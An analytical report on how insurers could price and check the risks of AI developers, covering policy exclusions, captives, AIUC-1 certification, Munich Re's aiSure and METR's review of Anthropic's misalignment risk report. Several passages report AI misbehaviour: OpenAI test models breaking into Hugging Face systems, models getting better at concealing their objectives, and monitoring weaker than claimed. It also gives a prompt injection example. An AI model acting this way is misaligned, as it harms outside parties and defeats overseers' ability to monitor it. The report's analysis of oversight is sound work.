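| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, libel | Lost data, most purely financial losses and, under the new exclusions, harm from AI |
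| Technology errors and omissions | Clients' financial losses from faulty products or services | Bodily injury, deliberate wrongdoing |
| Cyber | Attacks on the company's own systems, claims over stolen data | Harm that its models do elsewhere, large state-backed attacks |
| Media liability | Libel and copyright claims over published material | Knowing infringement, patents |
| Directors and officers | Suits against executives, often by shareholders | Injury and property damage, and sometimes anything involving AI |
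| Affirmative AI cover | AI failures that the policy names | Failures it does not name, losses above a low limit |

A developer's general liability and technology policies could both exclude some claims. For example, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. A claim over a death normally belongs under general liability, because technology policies tend to exclude bodily injury. If a developer's general liability insurer adds an AI exclusion, both policies might exclude a similar claim.

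Standard general liability policies cover copyright infringement only in the customer's advertising, so they don't cover claims over training a model on books. A media policy is a better fit, but its insurer could object that the developer knew what it was copying.

### What a discount is worth

Suppose a developer the size of Anthropic buys a policy with a $300 million limit, pays 5 per cent of the limit as its annual premium, and can earn a 20 per cent discount for better safeguards:

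> discount = $300 million × 0.05 × 0.20 = $3 million a year

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the discount is worth about 23 minutes of revenue. Even with a premium of 10 per cent and a discount of half, the developer would save $15 million, which is less than two hours of revenue.

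A developer can spend less freely than its revenue suggests. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A security manager with a fixed budget might welcome the $3 million discount, which would pay for a safeguard costing $2 million a year, such as some extra outside testing.

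The discount would not pay for anything that slows the business down. If a new model would bring in a tenth of the developer's revenue, delaying it by one day for more tests would put off about $18 million of sales, six times the discount. Some of those sales would come later, but others might go to a competitor. Anthropic warned investors that holding back a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position.

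The premium would have to be about $920 million for the 20 per cent discount to equal one day of revenue. If the premium were 5 per cent of the policy's limit, the policy would pay up to $18.5 billion, which is more than the roughly $16.3 billion provided by the whole American nuclear liability scheme.

An advantage of the small limit is that it creates little moral hazard. Trout argues that moral hazard depends mainly on the policy limit, and $300 million is too little to make a company this size careless. Trout also explains that large companies buy insurance for losses they could afford because they want the insurer's help with handling claims and preventing losses. A developer might take the insurer's advice because it is useful, but would lose little by ignoring it.

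### Whether refusing cover has more effect

Nuclear and cyber insurers influenced their customers more by refusing cover than by changing the price. CSIS gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance against spills and collisions for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

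The refusal worked because the ports enforced it. An AI developer needs no such permission to release a model, so a refusal would matter only if someone else required the cover, most likely the developer's customers, lenders or directors.

CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot prove they are insured. But a typical contract requires only a standard policy with a limit of a few million dollars, which a frontier developer can easily buy. That policy may satisfy the customer even if it excludes most of the harm the developer's models could cause. Large customers could insist on policies that explicitly cover AI, but they have few other AI developers to buy from.

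Lenders and suppliers have more at stake. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to Rijo, and the companies building data centres for it need it to stay solvent for years. But lenders usually require insurance on the collateral for a loan, such as a building full of chips. The insurer of that building is concerned with fire and flooding, and has little reason to ask what the models running there can do.

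Directors may be the most insistent on having insurance, because shareholders can sue them personally. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for insurance against such suits, and the risk of being sued grows once a company sells shares to the public. An insurer that threatened to withdraw this cover would probably get the board's attention.

However, a directors' insurer pays when shareholders sue, so it cares most about what the company tells investors. It might press for fuller warnings in the next filing without asking for better safeguards. Since 2022, Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has also let companies provide this cover through an insurer they own, called a captive, instead of buying it from an outside insurer.

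Insurers have in effect refused most of the cover that OpenAI and Anthropic would need for their largest risks. Both companies have kept releasing models, so the refusal does not seem to restrain them much at present.

### Captives and investors' money

In 2025 both companies were considering settling large claims with investors' money. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, according to Insurance Journal. It told the Financial Times that it had insurance but no captive at that time. Large technology companies often use captives for risks that outside insurers cover poorly or charge too much for.

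A captive has little reason to challenge its owner. Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive, which insures the developer for that amount. If the developer causes a $400 million loss, the captive pays, and the developer and the captive together are $400 million poorer, just as the developer would have been without the captive. A discount for better safeguards would only shift money between the two. The developer's executives also choose who runs the captive, so they can replace a manager who asks for too much.

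A captive is still useful because it sets aside money that the developer might otherwise have spent on chips. However, Criddle and Harris point out that one large claim can drain an underfunded captive. A captive also doesn't create the moral hazard that an outside insurer would, because the group still bears its own losses.

A captive can also buy reinsurance from an outside company. If a reinsurer agreed to pay $300 million of the $400 million loss, it would have a reason to inspect the developer. The reinsurer would then be the check on the developer, and how well this worked would depend on how much of the loss it bore and what it could see of the developer's work.

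### Are large developers judgment-proof?

Many arguments for AI insurance assume that developers could not pay the damages they may owe, but for most accidents the largest ones could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Its copyright settlement cost about eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. (Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as its shares rose, and that cash flow was positive.)

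Liability can therefore deter Anthropic from causing a loss of $100 million, or even $10 billion, without an insurer's help. For losses of that size, an insurer could still contribute expertise or correct executives who are too optimistic about their own models.

A catastrophe is different because the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. If the developer could lose only its $131 billion in cash, the safeguard would be worth just $655 million a year to it. Its owners would also lose the business, which is presumably worth much more than its cash, so the safeguard would be worth more than that to them. But if the business collapsed, victims could not collect much from it.

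Victims might not get all the cash either. Anthropic's computing commitments are nearly seven times the cash it has on hand. If a disaster drove away its customers, its computing suppliers would probably have claims on the same money as the victims. Anthropic also raised that money to spend it, so it may have less by the time an accident happens. And if its executives expected the government to rescue it, they would have even less reason to worry about a very large loss, an effect Trout calls "charity hazard".

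An outside insurer could correct these incentives only by bearing a large part of the catastrophic loss. A $300 million policy would cover only 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. The same safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $1.5 million a year, which is negligible compared with the $655 million the developer already saves.

### How contracts move losses to deployers

A wealthy developer may still owe its customers little, because its contracts can cap its liability. OpenAI, for example, caps its liability at 12 months' fees, which matters most when one fault harms many customers at once.

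Suppose 1,000 companies each pay a developer $100,000 a year under such terms, and a faulty model update costs each of them $5 million, or $5 billion in all. The developer owes them at most $100 million, and the companies bear the other $4.9 billion unless their own insurers pay. A $300 million policy would be large enough to cover the developer's $100 million.

That helps the insurer, but it weakens the incentive to prevent the fault. If the chance of such an update is 5 per cent a year and better testing would halve it, the testing would prevent $125 million of expected losses a year but save the developer and its insurer only $2.5 million between them. If the testing costs $20 million, neither gains by paying for it, unless the developer expects to lose customers after a bad update.

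An insurer that covered many of the deployers would get more of the benefit. An article published by LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, makes a similar point about fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer of the whole street gains from every fire that does not spread. If one insurer covered 400 of the 1,000 deployers in full, better testing would save it about $49 million a year after subtracting what it could recover from the developer. It could afford to pay for the testing itself, but no contract gives it a say in how the developer tests.

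The caps have exceptions. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone for certain claims, however large. Such a promise gives the developer a reason to prevent those claims. Courts may also refuse to enforce a cap in cases of fraud or, in some states, gross negligence.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It is hard to say which policy should pay for an accident like this, because neither a customer nor a criminal was using the models.

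The company whose systems the models enter bears the first losses. It has to find out what the models reached, secure its systems and perhaps warn its users, even if nothing turns out to be missing. The developer has to pay for its own investigation, and may owe damages to that company and to any users who were harmed.

The victim's own cyber policy is the most likely to pay. These policies usually cover the cost of responding to unauthorised access, whoever is responsible. An insurer might argue that its wording requires an attack by a person, but courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. An insurer that pays can normally take over the victim's right to sue whoever caused the loss, so if Hugging Face's insurer paid, it could try to recover the money from OpenAI. The cap on liability in OpenAI's customer terms would probably not apply, because the claim would concern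 a break-in rather than a service Hugging Face had bought.

The developer's policies cover the accident less clearly. General liability insurance covers only injury or damage to physical property. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers products and services sold to clients, not internal tests. Some cyber policies cover claims that the policyholder's computers attacked someone else, but insurers wrote them for hijacked computers, not a company's own model. A policy that specifically covers AI might pay if it includes models still in development.

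An insurer might also refuse to pay by arguing that the break-in was deliberate. Policies commonly exclude harm that the insured intended, and a model breaking into another company's systems does not look like a simple malfunction. But a model is not an insured person under ordinary policy wording, so the exclusion probably does not apply if nobody at the developer intended the intrusion.

OpenAI's insurers could have learned little about this risk from published safety reports, because developers usually issue them when they release a model. An insurer might have asked in a questionnaire whether OpenAI isolates the systems it tests models on, and OpenAI could have answered "yes" in good faith. To learn more, the insurer would have had to ask which unreleased models were under test, what they could do, who was watching them and what had gone wrong in earlier tests.

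Even full answers depend on how well the developer understands its own models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. An underwriter who relied on those measurements would miss the same problems as Anthropic.

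Hugging Face's insurer was in an even worse position. It could have inspected Hugging Face's defences thoroughly, but it had no contract with OpenAI and no reason to ask what OpenAI was testing that month.

OpenAI's insurers might not learn of such an incident through a claim. If the victim's losses were $5 million and OpenAI's retention was $10 million, OpenAI would pay all of it. An insurer that wants to learn from small accidents before a large one has to require the developer to report them even when the insurer owes nothing.

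## AIUC-1 and other policies that depend on tests of the AI system

A questionnaire would have given OpenAI's insurers little information about the models the company was testing. A few newer policies depend on tests of the AI system, or on records of how well it has worked. Most buyers of these policies deploy AI systems or build products on someone else's model, so the insurers learn about frontier developers only indirectly.

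The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, makes tests a condition of cover. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a plan to write a safety standard for AI agents, have auditors check agents against it, and insure the ones that pass. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe each agent is.

### From application to certificate

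Suppose a software company sells retailers an AI agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. To get insurance from AIUC, the company needs a certificate that the agent meets the AIUC-1 standard. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company largely decides which agent, tools and data to certify. It could certify the refund agent and leave out a version that can also change delivery addresses.

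AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements, covering security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. One deals with hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. It prescribes specific safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against source documents. According to Trout and colleagues, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations.

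AIUC finds where the agent falls short of the standard and helps the company fix those problems. According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC then attacks the working agent. Some of the attacks are prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the agent reads. A tester might send a complaint containing an instruction to refund a hundred times the price.

Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the evidence includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs, which is far more than most cyber insurers see. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, so a buyer should ask what the testers tried.

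### Quarterly tests and renewal

The AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added a large set for voice agents.

It is unclear what happens to an agent that fails a quarterly test. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says AIUC has published no procedure for repairs and no grace period. Mindgard sells security tests for AI, so it gains if companies worry about failing. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers run two rounds of audits, with time for repairs in between. A company that still had not fixed the problem would pay more or lose the chance to renew. That would give companies a reason to fix what the tests find, but AIUC has not said publicly that its own policies work this way.

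Losing the certificate could be worse for the refund company than paying a higher premium. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small AI companies need insurance to win large customers, and need safeguards to get the insurance. This works only if the customers ask for it. Zeltser considers such requests the clearest reason to get certified. But frontier developers have had no trouble selling their models without AIUC-1.

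### Who pays when a certified agent fails

AIUC designs, prices and sells the policies on behalf of a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. AIUC itself is not a licensed insurer, according to Mindgard, which names Beazley as one of its insurer partners. AIUC earns a commission, and its contracts may include a bonus when claims are low.

Suppose AIUC sells the refund company a $20 million policy for a $1 million premium. AIUC keeps 20 per cent of the premium as commission and gets another 5 per cent in years with few claims. If attackers then take over the agent and cause a $20 million loss, the insurer pays $20 million and AIUC does not get its $50,000 bonus.

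AIUC would also lose some of its reputation for judging agents well, and perhaps its partner, a serious threat to a start-up whose business depends mostly on these. But if large losses are rare, it could collect commissions for many years before anyone discovered that its tests were too easy. The insurer has much more to lose, and it depends on AIUC's judgement unless it runs its own checks.

### The ElevenLabs policy

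In February 2026 ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices and voice agents, announced the first policy based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Its announcement attributes the cover to unnamed "leading insurers" and does not state the limit, premium or exclusions. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and leaked data, according to *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist.

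Customers have built more than three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform, and Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can cover agents that customers deploy. ElevenLabs says an agent built on its platform is up to 75 per cent of the way to certification, so the customer still has work to do to get it certified. One customer, whose agent handles property enquiries, needed four weeks. If the policy covers customers' uncertified agents, the insurers are relying on tests of the platform to judge agents that nobody has tested individually.

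ElevenLabs does not say how many of the 5,835 tests its agents failed. Even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt about how often they fail. By a common rule of thumb, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, which is about 1 in 1,900 for 5,835 tests. A risk category with an average share of the tests, about 417, could still have a failure rate of 1 in 139. The real uncertainty is larger, because many tests in AIUC's library are variations on the same attack and so are not fully independent.

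### From test scores to a premium

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for turning such tests into a price. Slightly simplified, it is:

> premium = cost per incident × chance of an incident per use × number of uses × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments depend on the agent's safeguards, the industry it works in, and the danger that many customers will claim at once.

Suppose the refund agent handles a million conversations a year, and one in 100,000 leads to a $20,000 claim. The insurer expects ten claims, or $200,000. If the adjustments multiply this by 1.5 and profit is 25 per cent of the premium, the premium is $400,000. A filter that halves the failure rate cuts the premium to $200,000, so the company saves money if the filter costs less than $200,000 a year. Cyber insurers have rarely been able to reward a precaution this precisely.

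Showing that an agent fails only once in 100,000 ordinary conversations would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure, roughly 50 times as many tests as ElevenLabs' agents went through. Hostile tests are harder than ordinary conversations, so passing one is stronger evidence, but nobody can say how much stronger without insurance claims to compare the scores with. For now, test scores are probably more useful for ranking agents than for setting premiums.

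### Munich Re's aiSure

The German reinsurer Munich Re sells cover that is easier to price. Under one version of its aiSure product, it pays when a model misses a performance level agreed in advance, whether or not anyone sues. It has sold such policies since 2018, when it insured a model that detects fraud, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. (It also offers liability cover for hallucinations, discrimination and copyright infringement.)

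The insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of this cover in partnership with Munich Re. For example, a policy might guarantee that a property model will come within 10 per cent of the sale price, or that a fraud detector will catch 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

Suppose a company guarantees that its model will get no more than 2 per cent of decisions wrong. Over a year the model makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent wrong, and each extra error costs $200:

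> payment = (5% − 2%) × 100,000 × $200 = $600,000

The policy does not pay for the first 2,000 errors. They cost $400,000, and work much like a retention.

Before selling a policy, Munich Re reviews how the company built and monitors the model, including whether the training data was representative. It then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to miss the target. These results come from real use, unlike those from AIUC's simulated attacks, but the records usually belong to the company that wants the cover or to its customers.

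The payment also depends on how errors are counted. If the customer checks a random sample of 400 decisions, chance alone could put the measured error rate anywhere from about 3 to 7 per cent, and the payment anywhere from $200,000 to $1 million. Checking 10,000 decisions would narrow the payment to between about $520,000 and $680,000. Some errors are never found, however many decisions are checked. For example, a fraud detector's measured error rate will be too low if nobody discovers the fraud it missed.

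Munich Re's *aiSure* page says this kind of insurance suits frequent, small losses. It works for tasks with a right answer that somebody eventually learns. It would reveal little about the risk of catastrophe, because one disastrous decision in 100,000 raises the error rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

### Armilla, Testudo, CFC and AXA XL

Other insurers also name AI in their policies, but not all test it. Armilla (2026), a start-up that writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, includes an independent certification of the AI system with each policy. Its standalone cover pays for legal costs and damages when AI fails to perform as intended. Armilla also sells this cover alongside a cyber policy from the insurer Chaucer. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* reports that the two companies have agreed in advance how to split a loss that involves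 both policies, which should prevent some disputes over which policy covers a claim.

Testudo, another start-up with Lloyd's backing, can quote a price within an hour, its chief executive told Ross (2026). It asks about the customer's business, the supplier of the underlying model, and how the customer uses the model. It also scans American lawsuits to see where claims are coming from. Its policies pay up to $9.25 million for claims by outsiders over what an AI system produces, according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*.

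In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC announced that it was adding explicit AI wording to seven of its existing policies (CFC, 2026). According to Coverager's *CFC adds affirmative AI coverage across insurance portfolio*, CFC regards AI as making familiar risks worse and did not create a separate AI policy.

AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policies that covers tampering with training data, careless use of other people's material in training, and liability under the European Union's AI Act. Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks* reports that the addition does not cover risks from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which many businesses use.

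| Insurer | What triggers payment | Limit | What the underwriter relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Liability because AI did not perform as intended | $25 million | An independent assessment of the system |
| Testudo | Claims by outsiders over AI output | $9.25 million | The model's supplier, the use, the business, and lawsuits against others |
| CFC | The events that the existing policy covers, with AI named | Presumably the existing policy's | Presumably the usual application |
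| AXA XL | Named problems with a company's own generative AI | Presumably within the cyber policy's | Presumably the usual cyber application |

Only Armilla seems to examine each customer's system, so a company can have affirmative cover without an insurer having looked at its AI. Testudo's method has one advantage as a check on frontier developers, because Testudo could charge more to customers of a developer whose models attract more lawsuits. But lawsuits take years, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the pattern is clear.

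### The model behind the product

Suppose the refund agent runs on a frontier developer's model. AIUC can attack the agent thousands of times, and the auditor can read the refund company's code. But neither can examine how the developer trained the model or see the developer's unpublished test results. AIUC-1 contains no requirements for the model's supplier. If the model misbehaves only in conditions that the tests do not reproduce, AIUC and the insurer depend on the developer to have noticed the problem and disclosed it.

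The developer may also change the model between tests. If an update arrives on a random day, the agent will run on the new version for about six weeks, on average, before the next quarterly test, or about 125,000 conversations at a million a year. The insurer could require the company to stay on one version until AIUC has tested the next, but this would also delay security fixes, a trade-off much like the one CrowdStrike's customers faced.

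Developers' records matter again after a loss if the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues advise. Under this exclusion, if the refund agent pays out $3 million in false refunds, the company collects only if the fault was its own. The company would therefore have reason to blame its own instructions to the agent, and the insurer would have reason to blame the model.

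To settle this, an investigator might run the same requests on the model without the company's additions and see whether it makes the same mistake. That requires good logs and access to the old version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers could not really enforce the exclusion without such records.

A longer-term proposal is for developers and cloud companies to send insurers data about their customers. The data could show which version of a model a customer runs, whether the customer has switched off any safety filters, and what actions its agents take. This would be cheaper than frequent audits and more current than an annual form. A developer has little reason to misreport a customer's settings, so the data would probably be a good check on deployers. But a developer has an interest in how insurers explain its model's failures,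 so its data on those failures would need an outside check.

### AIUC's conflicts of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose income came from the companies they rated.

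AIUC's founders answer that bad certificates would cost them money through insurance losses. Weil prefers insurers to auditors for the same reason, but the argument applies less to AIUC, which earns commission while another company pays the claims.

AIUC adds to the problem by telling applicants how to close the gaps and then testing the result, since a failed test may reflect badly on its own advice. ANI's engineers also recommend improvements to the nuclear plants they inspect, but ANI's members pay if those plants harm the public.

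Outside auditors offer some protection. Schellman says it does not advise the companies it audits. But the applicant chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing policies, processes and operational controls, which leaves the technical tests to AIUC. The insurers behind the policies could reduce the conflict of interest by paying other testers to attack a random sample of certified agents.

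AIUC also has ties to frontier developers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in it, and Kvist used to lead a product at Anthropic. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on the board of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. AIUC's July 2026 report, by Trout and colleagues, had co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and QBE, an insurer that also backs Testudo. According to the report, authorship does not imply that an author endorses every claim in it or that their employer agrees.

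These connections bring AIUC knowledge that few insurers have. They would be more worrying if AIUC certified the developers' own models. AIUC-1 leaves out model suppliers, which benefits them, but this has an ordinary explanation, since the standard is for companies that deploy agents, which cannot tell their suppliers what to do. The report also suggests that frontier developers insure each other against catastrophes, an arrangement that could cost them a great deal.

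AIUC's conflict of interest is easier to see in the report's comparison of AIUC-1 with three rival standards. The report discloses AIUC's interest, applies the same criteria to all four standards, and says that AIUC-1 is burdensome and changes often. But it also says that the best standard for insurers would require minimum test scores, and that AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that does.

### Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent

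AIUC's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which fire insurers set up in 1894 to test electrical equipment. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. The law did not require UL's mark, but insurers, shops and wholesalers came to look for it. Electrical codes later required some products to be certified by UL or a similar body.

Trout and colleagues give the example of a device that cuts the power when it detects sparking in a circuit. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard for it in 1996, and the American electrical code required it in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27 per cent. Improvements in wiring and appliances may explain part of the drop.

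UL is a good precedent for insurers paying for tests, but its structure differed from AIUC's. Insurers that would have to pay for fires funded UL as a separate laboratory, and it did not earn a commission on policies for the products it approved. AIUC-1 would be closer to this model if a group of insurers took it over and AIUC only sold cover. Alternatively, the government could license verifiers, as CSIS proposes, and AIUC would no longer decide who is fit to audit against its standard.

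An electrical appliance also stays much the same after it leaves the factory. The four years from UL's investigation to the code's requirement would cover several generations of AI models. Quarterly revisions help AIUC-1 keep up but make its results harder to compare over time, since an agent may score worse than it did last quarter only because the test was harder.

### No public claims record

Neither AIUC nor the other specialist insurers have published figures on claims under these policies. Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at Mosaic, told The Royal Gazette that cover for models that miss their targets already had claims experience, but the newspaper gives no numbers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

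Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as evidence that careful underwriting works. They rank the 20 largest groups of American cyber insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims and related legal costs. The gap between the best-performing quarter of these insurers and the worst-performing quarter widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They take this as a sign that the best insurers chose their customers better and helped them avoid losses. But ranking insurers by their results will always produce a gap, even if the best were only lucky. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers had the lowest loss ratios year after year.

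They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70 per cent over four years, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. Insurers may account for some of the difference, though companies that buy cover may also have been more careful to begin with.

AIUC could provide better evidence fairly soon by publishing how many agents fail each quarterly test and how many of those keep their cover. Comparing claims would take longer. A cyber insurer such as Beazley probably already covers many companies with uncertified agents, so it could compare their losses with those of AIUC's customers. It would have to allow for the likelihood that companies seeking certification are more careful.

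## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: what an underwriter could learn about a developer

Insurers of ordinary AI products may eventually collect enough claims to check whether their tests work. Insurers of frontier developers can't count on this, because there are only a handful of developers and the losses that worry insurers most have not happened.

Suppose five developers have each operated for two years without causing a catastrophe. That gives an insurer ten developer-years of experience. The highest yearly chance of catastrophe, p, that fits this record at the usual 95 per cent confidence is the one that would still produce ten clean years 5 per cent of the time:

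> (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 per cent

On a policy with a $1 billion limit, the expected loss could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $259 million a year. To bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent, the insurer would need about 300 clean developer-years, or 60 years with five developers, and the models would have to stay much the same throughout.

Few underwriters would put the chance near 26 per cent, but the record isn't enough to settle the question, so they would be relying on their judgement of the models and safeguards. That judgement may be poor. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, yet in another survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

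An underwriter therefore has to rely on tests and risk reports, and developers produce most of both. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report on the risks from its models. In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report and the review together are probably the closest thing the public has to an underwriting file on a frontier developer.

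### What Anthropic claimed

The report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release.

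Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. In summary, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it were wrong.

The claim about missed misalignment matters most to an insurer because it concerns what the developer may not know. Anthropic supports the claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It says each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" overall.

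That conclusion depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Suppose each would look reassuring 30 per cent of the time even if a model were badly misaligned. All four would then look reassuring less than 1 per cent of the time if they were unrelated, but the figure could be close to 30 per cent if they all depended on the same ability to recognise misalignment. Anthropic gathered and interpreted all four, so an underwriter should assume they overlap a good deal. Anthropic also had its model Claude review the assessment, which adds little independence.

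### What METR saw, and why it agreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

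METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An underwriter should care a great deal about that reasoning, because a model's limits disappear when the developer trains a better one, whereas a safeguard may still work a year later. A one-year policy sold on the day METR published its review would run until 15 months after the last events in Anthropic's report. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that pace held, agents would be completing tasks about 14 times as long by the end of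 the policy as at the time of those last events.

Anthropic's internal version also contained examples that were left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If an insurer set a premium on the assumption that monitoring stopped 90 per cent of harmful actions in time, and it stopped only 70 per cent, three times as many would get through and the expected loss would triple. METR published its opinion but could not publish the examples, so an outside underwriter knows which way to adjust the premium but not by how much.

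METR's earlier reviews also show how much an assessment can depend on material outside the developer's report. METR's May 2026 review examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and overly coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field.

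In its March 2026 review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR gave weight to several weeks of public use without a major incident. It would have been less confident otherwise. A few weeks of heavy use provides good evidence about common failures, but almost none about a disaster that might happen once in a hundred years.

METR's access has also varied. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had written answers and interviews with staff as well as the report. An insurer that gave a discount for "a METR review" without specifying the access required would not know how much information the review was based on.

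### What premium could the public report support?

An insurer can't set a price from a rating of "low". On a $1 billion policy, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a full payout would make the expected annual loss $1 million, and a 1 in 100 chance would make it $10 million. Both chances might reasonably count as low. A precise figure from Anthropic would help only if the insurer had reason to trust it.

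How much a favourable review should lower the premium depends on how often the reviewer would approve a dangerous developer. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe developer has a 0.2 per cent chance a year of a $1 billion claim, and a dangerous one has a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that the reviewer would approve a safe developer 90 per cent of the time.

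| Evidence the insurer has | Chance a dangerous developer would be approved | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No review | – | $26 million |
| Approval from a weak review | 60% | $21.2 million |
| Approval from a strong review | 10% | $6.8 million |

METR had doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that METR's approval in October was closer to the weak review. In this example, approval from a weak review justifies a discount of less than a fifth, while approval from a strong one would justify almost three quarters. The insurer could therefore offer a much lower premium to a developer that lets reviewers see more.

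The insurer would also need to know which losses the premium covered. Anthropic's report concerns catastrophes, including those from chemical and biological weapons. It is a poor guide to smaller claims, such as those for breaking into another company's systems, but a policy with a limit of a few hundred million dollars might pay many of those before it paid for a catastrophe.

An underwriter could make more use of the public report by setting conditions on coverage. For example, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on those platforms. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so it could honestly have told an insurer that the classifiers were running.

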